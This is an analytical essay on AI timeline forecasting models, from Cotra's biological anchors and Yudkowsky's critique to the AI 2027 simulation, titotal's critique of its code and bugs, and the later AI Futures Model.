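Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole approach was a mistake. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec in 1988. Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would reach it by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

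Yudkowsky argues that the date of AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind needs at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can extrapolate the first from a graph, but he says we know almost nothing about the third, and that not knowing one factor is enough to ruin the forecast. He also expected researchers to find a method that needs less computing long before the brute-force one became feasible, so he thought the model's dates, if wrong, were too late.

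Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, whose prediction was closer to "between 2010 and 2030" with wide error bars. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky objected that the essay mostly attacked assumptions the report did not make. He called the method the biggest influence on his own timelines apart from his trust in other people's judgement. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended a more modest use of the method. It argued that if training one enormous model is a wasteful but workable route to transformative AI, the date when someone can afford to do so is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, and a better idea could only bring that date forward.

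Cotra's caveats only partly fit this reading. She thought the model's probability of transformative AI was too high for early dates, because the model ignores obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because researchers will probably have found other ways to build it by then.

So far, Yudkowsky has been right about the direction of the error, but the reason was faster progress within deep learning, which no new paradigm has replaced. His critics in the 2025 discussion added that he had never published a comparable forecast that others could check. They thought his 2017 even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030 might turn out to be too early by as much as Cotra was too late. He replied that saying "I don't know" is better than publishing numbers built on false premises.

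Because Cotra had written down each assumption, readers could find and repair the bad one. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out early that the algorithmic forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers. By August 2022, a commenter on Cotra's update had asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year.

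### Who changed the numbers

One defence of the report is that readers don't have to accept its conclusion. Kokotajlo wrote beneath Cotra's announcement that everyone should derive their timelines from some variation of her model. He compared it to a climate model rather than a line drawn through past temperatures. Someone who thought data, not computing, would hold AI back could still use Cotra's model by raising the requirement and entering a trend for data collection.

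In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the commenter jacob_cannell accepted this but added that "most people won't do that" and would look only at the default median.

Kokotajlo is the best documented example of someone who put his own values into the model. In a 2025 discussion, he recalled going through the spreadsheet, replacing each parameter with a value he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Another participant replied that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people must be choosing the date first and then looking for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo thought the model had mostly shaped his intuitions rather than the reverse, though he admitted that it was hard to tell.

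He was recalling events from five years earlier, but his account fits his move to a 2030 median in the year after the LessWrong thread. He has said that his later work builds on hers. So in his case, changed inputs did affect the public debate, although others dispute how much her work influenced his later models.

Other evidence that people use the default is mostly anecdotal. In its guide, Epoch AI supposes that few people have read the full report, but says the report's results have already informed work on AI governance. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, a later review, recommends itself to people who "defer to the report to determine [their] AI timelines". Kokotajlo complained about readers who averaged the date from Cotra's model with one based on economic growth.

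Even Cotra's revision circulated as a single number. The day after she published it, Stein-Perlman (2022) linked to it in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Within a day, a reader suggested adding "~15% probability by 2030" to the title so that people would not think they were safe until 2040.

The default's effect on decisions is less clear. Open Philanthropy probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), so its view of the date mattered. Yudkowsky claimed in December 2025 that the 30-year median had steered its funding and crowded out better views. Others in the discussion denied this, saying that many staff had shorter timelines and that most AI safety money went to projects meant for worlds where AI came early or was especially dangerous.

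One participant compared the median to a life expectancy. In 1990, a 52-year-old American woman could expect to live about 30 more years, but 5% of them died within 15. Nobody would say that her insurer had a "doctrine" that she would die in 2020. By the same reasoning, a reader of the full 2020 curve would have prepared for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, which the median of 2050 alone gave no reason to do.

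Cotra's announcement shows that she expected this problem, but asking people not to share graphs was unlikely to prevent it. A calculator could do more by first showing the whole curve and two or three contrasting sets of inputs.

### Davidson's playground and GATE

Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, had a spreadsheet version of his model by December 2021 and published it in early 2023. In Cotra's model, trends continue at the same pace however capable AI becomes, but in Davidson's, AI that can do part of the research speeds it up, so the next improvement comes sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change alone moved the median year from 2053 to 2043.

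The model has a public website, the takeoff-speeds playground, where visitors can set the computing needed for AI that can do every cognitive task. They can also set the gap between that amount and the computing needed for AI that can do a fifth of such tasks, weighted by economic value. The gap largely determines how long the transition takes, which Cotra's model could not estimate because it treated transformative AI as a single threshold.

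GATE, which Epoch released in 2025, adds a model of the economy. A visitor can again change the computing needed for full automation, and can also change economic assumptions such as how easily automated tasks can substitute for those that still need people. The website then plots investment, automation and economic growth over time. Spending on training depends on how much investors stand to gain, whereas in Cotra's model it follows a path that the user enters. A visitor to GATE who makes automation easier will therefore also see more investment in it.

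## The AI 2027 simulation and the AI Futures Model

Like Davidson's model, the simulation behind *AI 2027* lets AI speed up the research that improves it. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote it because they thought there were no good scenarios that tried to play the future of AI all the way through.

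The simulation was meant to show that 2027 was a plausible date. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a superhuman coder as an AI system that a company could use to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Kokotajlo's and Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, but 2027 was the most likely single year because their distributions had long upper tails.

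### Extending the trend in task length

The simpler of the simulation's two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland gave his other inputs as 80% intervals, which the program converts into lognormal distributions.

| Input | 80% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|
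| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 1 month to 1,200 years | 10 years |
| Time for the horizon to double | 2.5 to 9 months | about 4.5 months |
| Extra time to become cheap and fast enough | 0.5 to 30 months | about 4 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 0.25 to 6 months | 1.2 months |

Lifland thought AI able to do six-month tasks in a real company could probably replace the company's coders. He raised the required task length to 10 years because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and because the people METR timed were neither the best experts nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic put the required length at about six weeks.

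The program also drew the shape of the growth. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, where every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to *superexponential* growth, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The remaining 10% went to growth that slows down. For the superexponential case, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 16.3 doublings, counting a year as 2,000 working hours. Those doublings take 73 months if growth is exponential and 37 if it is superexponential. Adding four months for cost and speed brings the totals to 77 and 41 months.

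These figures are months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the program shortens them because AI helps with the research. In Lifland's median case, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the coder arrives. Half of all progress comes from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, so the overall rate is the average of this multiplier and 1. With the published code's rule for the multipliers in between, the 77 months shrink to about 40 and the 41 to about 21. Subtracting the internal lead puts the coder's arrival in mid-2028 or around the end of 2026, respectively. Lifland's median over all runs was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

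The two ends of Lifland's interval for the required horizon differ by a factor of 14,400. Before counting any help from AI, they are reached about five years apart on the exponential curve but only 13 months apart on the superexponential one. Nearly half of his runs use the superexponential curve, and in those runs his uncertainty about the horizon a coder needs has little effect on the forecast date.

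### Adding up the gaps

Lifland preferred the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between those tasks and a superhuman coder. The table gives each forecaster's median and 80% interval in months of progress at the 2024 rate. FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters, contributed its own estimates.

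| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
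| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

The program drew the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, because if one skill is hard for AI, the others probably are too. The Uncertain Future's formulas could not represent this correlation. Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, but the simulated total is typically longer because each lognormal has a long upper tail. His feedback gap, for instance, has a median of six months but a mean of about 21 months.

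Most of these intervals are judgements about AI systems that do not exist yet. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed ranges for three factors (1 to 18 months, 2 to 10, and 10% to 50%) and asked OpenAI's o3-mini model to multiply them. He accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right. If the three ranges are 80% intervals of independent lognormal distributions, the 80% interval for their product is about 0.7 to 27 months.

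The gaps method gave medians of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then set their final forecasts one or two years later than these medians to allow for what the model left out. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's own account, warns that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor, such as government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and companies that stumble or don't prioritize superhuman coders.

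### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a long examination of the code. The critique objects most strongly to the superexponential curve. As the number of doublings grows, the formula above approaches 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, and the formula gives meaningless complex numbers for any later date.

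The starting horizon does not affect the 45 months, which depend only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction in each later one. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds almost 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years on the exponential curve but delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months on the superexponential one. The original program fixed the 10% in every run, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

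titotal then ran the model backwards, to check whether it agreed with the past. It implied that AI research in 2022 ran at about 0.6 of its 2024 speed, so that AI had made research 66% faster since then. Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. With the speed-ups included, the superexponential curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

The published material did not always match the code. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicted that AI would reach expert level in 2026, but the code instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fit's 80% interval. titotal first wrote that the description omitted these ranges, then found them in a table and apologised. The fit also depended on a guess that the maximum score was about 2.0, with expert level at 1.5. If the guess had been 1.4, the curve would never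 have reached expert level.

The graph most readers saw did not come from the simulation either. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the code used 10%. The graph also left out the two earliest models in METR's data and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had posted versions of the graph with new results added, as tentative support for the forecast.

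### What the authors conceded

The authors paid titotal $500 and replied at length in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The poor match with the past came largely from a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code set the research multiplier to the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *added* speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. Under his rule, the multiplier can't fall below 1 when projected backwards, so the model no longer implies that AI once slowed research down. In the example above, 77 months of progress now take about 50 calendar months instead of 40. Across all runs, fixing the bug moved the median nine months later.

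With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits METR's past data well and the exponential one fits worse. The authors call this mostly luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

They apologised for the graph and found a further bug in it: each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon got 15% easier, when it should have been each doubling of the horizon itself. They denied that the graph had exaggerated their case, pointing out that it showed longer horizons in 2025 than the simulation's typical run, so new results would have looked like stronger support if plotted against the real forecast. They were right about the new results, but readers still judged the model by a curve it had not produced.

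They also withdrew one argument for superexponential growth after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. Lifland and Jurkovic had thought progress was more superexponential than it looked because companies now release models sooner after training them. But if the delay falls from seven months to one, two models that were ready 24 months apart come out only 18 months apart, which makes progress look faster than it was.

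Lifland later found a mistake in his estimate of the cost-and-speed gap. If making workers 30 times faster is equivalent to having 900 (30²) times as many, then 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast, provide 27,000 times as much parallel labour. Reasoning this way, he would have estimated 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, instead of 6.9 months.

### Must the horizon become infinite?

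The authors kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it more than 45% probability. A task's length is the time people need to do it, so an AI that can do everything human experts can, at least 80% of the time, has an infinite 80% horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

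titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, since a person given enough time could accomplish almost anything. Lifland replied with a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times. In the time one ordinary coder needs for a task, they can make 100 attempts. If they can recognise a success and the attempts are independent, a 1.6% chance per attempt gives them an 80% chance overall, however long the task is.

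But this argument has little bearing on the next few years, because growth could stay nearly exponential and bend upwards only just before AI overtakes people, which the authors accept is conceivable. Their other argument, which applies sooner, is that long tasks all depend on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so AI that has learnt to do month-long projects may need little more to do year-long ones. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects.

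Lifland estimated by intuition that each doubling of the horizon is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at a constant 7%, or after 15 months at a constant 30%. He concluded that the curve he had used was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but kept it because he found no better curve that was as simple.

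The authors replied that the Reddit user should have changed the doubling time along with the starting horizon. In their view, the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a shorter horizon requires slower doublings. A superexponential curve that doubles every 4.5 months at 15 minutes would have taken over 16 years for its first doubling from 15 nanoseconds, and about 159 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the objection to the curve itself, but a visitor who changes only one of these numbers in the code will still get a strange result without any warning. The linked inputs for algorithmic progress in the biological anchors model have the same problem.

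### Six curves through the same points

A simulation that draws its inputs from ranges covers uncertainty about those inputs, but it covers uncertainty about the equations only if the author includes rival equations and gives each a probability. Lifland and Jurkovic did this for the three kinds of growth, though they used only one formula for each kind.

titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. The fits were almost equally good. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, endorsing none of them, to show how many stories 11 data points allow.

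| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's horizon | Reaches Lifland's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast 2024–2025 trend continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up slowly | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

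Some of these curves ignore the oldest or newest points, each for a plausible reason. The authors liked the argument in this table and said it could have appeared on their own blog, but they disagree with titotal about what follows from it. titotal thinks extra equations make a model worse when there is so little data to test them. The authors reply that without those equations they would have to adjust for the missing factors by intuition, and nobody could inspect the adjustment.

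Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the dispute in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks much of it is about how closely a model must match past data, and that titotal sometimes demands too much. The bug suggests that titotal was right to demand at least a test, since running the model backwards before publication would have exposed a nine-month error. But even a perfect match would not have shown which of the two fitted curves to use, because they differ in their 2030 values despite having the same past values.

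### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team replaced both methods with a single model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding (an "automated coder") and when it will reach later milestones, up to superintelligence. Although an automated coder is a somewhat lower bar than a superhuman coder, the new dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than those of the AI 2027 models. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

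The model represents AI progress as growth in effective computing, which again combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Research improves the algorithms, and the amount of research depends on two things:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Throughput is how many experiments the company gets through, and it rises with coding labour and with the computing power available for experiments. The growth rate of software efficiency is then

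research effort / (software efficiency)^β

where β measures how much harder research becomes as the easy discoveries run out. If β is 1, researchers who have made software four times as efficient need four times the effort to keep improving it at the same rate. If β is 0.5, they need only twice the effort. Progress accelerates when AI adds effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

AI first adds effort by speeding up coding. In the model, faster coders are worth more than extra coders, so AI equivalent to having 1.8 times as many coders speeds up coding by a factor of only √1.8, or about 1.34. Later, AI also improves research taste, which grows with effective computing. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so average taste rises slowly until AI overtakes most of the staff.

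The model now uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective computing an automated coder needs. It measures each doubling of the time horizon in powers of ten of effective computing instead of months. At Lifland's median, each doubling needs 8% fewer powers of ten than the last, so 16.3 doublings need about as many as 9.3 doublings equal to the first. If the doublings don't get easier, they need 75% more powers of ten.

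*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) directs readers to an interactive website where they can change the model's inputs. Five main sliders control the most influential inputs, and checkboxes under the advanced settings switch off parts of the model. The site also stores individual forecasters' settings, so a visitor can open Kokotajlo's version from January 2026 and change it. His settings and Lifland's use the same equations but produce medians about two years apart.

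The slider for how much easier each doubling gets is still crucial. When one visitor set it to no change, the forecast date for the automated coder moved to 2042. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. According to the note, the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to settle this input's value, and it suggests directly measuring how much AI speeds up developers' work. Someone who expects the 2049 date would then have to account for how much that speed-up has already grown since 2025.

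METR's model doesn't distinguish research taste from coding, so it can't predict how quickly superintelligence would follow nearly complete automation of AI research. But its date for that automation, about 2032, is close to the AI Futures forecasts. This suggests that the AI Futures Model's early dates do not come from its extra equations, though both models could be wrong in the same way.

### New data and new equations

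Lifland's published medians have moved in both directions since AI 2027 came out.

| Date of forecast | Milestone and basis | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, original time-horizon model | August 2027 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder, revised model | February 2029 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder, after all corrections | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, AI Futures Model | Early 2032 |
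| April 2026 | Automated coder, updated forecast | Mid-2030 |

The first 27 months of delay came from corrections to the model, not from slower AI. The largest part of the May revision, 13 months, came from modelling diminishing returns to research properly. Another five months came from letting superexponential growth begin at longer horizons instead of at the start. Lifland made these changes after feedback from another critic, Peter Johnson, who also received $500. Together, the corrections cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The shift to 2032 came from the new model, and would have been larger if the milestone had not become easier.

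The step back to 2030 at least partly reflected new evidence. In December 2025 the authors thought that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 to 6 months, slower than the 4.5 months they had first assumed. In their April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At those two rates, 16.3 equal doublings would take about 94 months and 69 months, respectively. According to AI Productivity (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update.

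One reason was that the team had switched to a newer version of METR's benchmark. A new benchmark changes the measured time horizons of old AI models as well as new ones, so some of the shift may come from the change in benchmark rather than from better AI. A forecaster could separate the two effects by running the old forecasting model on the new measurements and the new forecasting model on the old ones.

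The AI 2027 team has assessed some of its own past claims. Kokotajlo wrote in spring 2025 that new results seemed consistent with superexponential growth, though it was "way too early to call". The team later described these results as minor evidence, mostly about the speed of doubling. According to a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Kokotajlo had noticed by the end of the year that a new OpenAI model pointed to a likely return to the slower seven-month trend.

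Lifland had set his final forecast later than either method's because he expected the factors they omitted to cause more delay than speed-up. In December 2025 he thought this judgement had been right so far. It is hard to credit the simulation for that, since his judgement was that the simulation's median was too early. The April update also moved back towards earlier dates, which shows how provisional such assessments are before the coder arrives.

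### One distribution for an imprecise belief

Someone who accepts the equations may still object to the single curve they produce. Suppose a modeller has to enter a median and considers both 40 and 50, with no reason to prefer either. If she enters 45, the program treats it like any other number and gives a probability of, say, 20% for an automated coder by 2030, which is more exact than her belief. Widening the distribution does not help, because it still gives one exact probability for every date.

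The alternative is to keep every distribution she finds reasonable and report the range of answers. She may still have good reasons to reject a median of 2060, even if she can't choose between 2030 and 2035. METR's 2028 to 2049 is a range of this kind. It shows how far the forecast moves when a doubtful input changes, whereas an 80% interval shows where the date will probably fall if the inputs' distributions are right.

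titotal went further and declined to offer any alternative forecast, since precise dates would only "cement overconfidence". titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of the technical criticism but finds titotal too confident about this conclusion.

Lifland replies with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a great deal now and pays off over decades. If she ignores AI as too speculative, she acts as though it were far away. If she avoids expensive commitments because the future is uncertain, she acts as though it might be near. Either way she relies on a forecast, and refusing to write it down only makes it harder to criticise. "Extreme uncertainty" is also ambiguous, because it could describe an equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years or a belief that gives some weight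 to AI companies' predictions that AGI is a few years away, and these call for opposite plans.

This is a good answer to people who refuse to use numbers, but it is weaker against someone who reports several distributions, because she has stated her commitments and their limits. A reader of the LessWrong copy makes this distinction, suggesting that people who distrust a single probability mean that we should choose the action whose worst result across all the reasonable distributions is least bad. He still prefers building a model, since it rules out some of those distributions.

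The choice between one distribution and several can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $7 million and would prevent a loss of $30 million if an automated coder arrives by 2030. A forecaster who enters 20% expects to lose $6 million without the precaution, so she does not buy it. If she enters 10% to 30% instead, the expected loss is between $3 million and $9 million, and she buys it under the worst-case rule. But that rule depends only on the upper end of her range. If the upper end were 23%, she would not buy, and she may find it as hard to choose between 23% and 30% as she did between 40 and 50.
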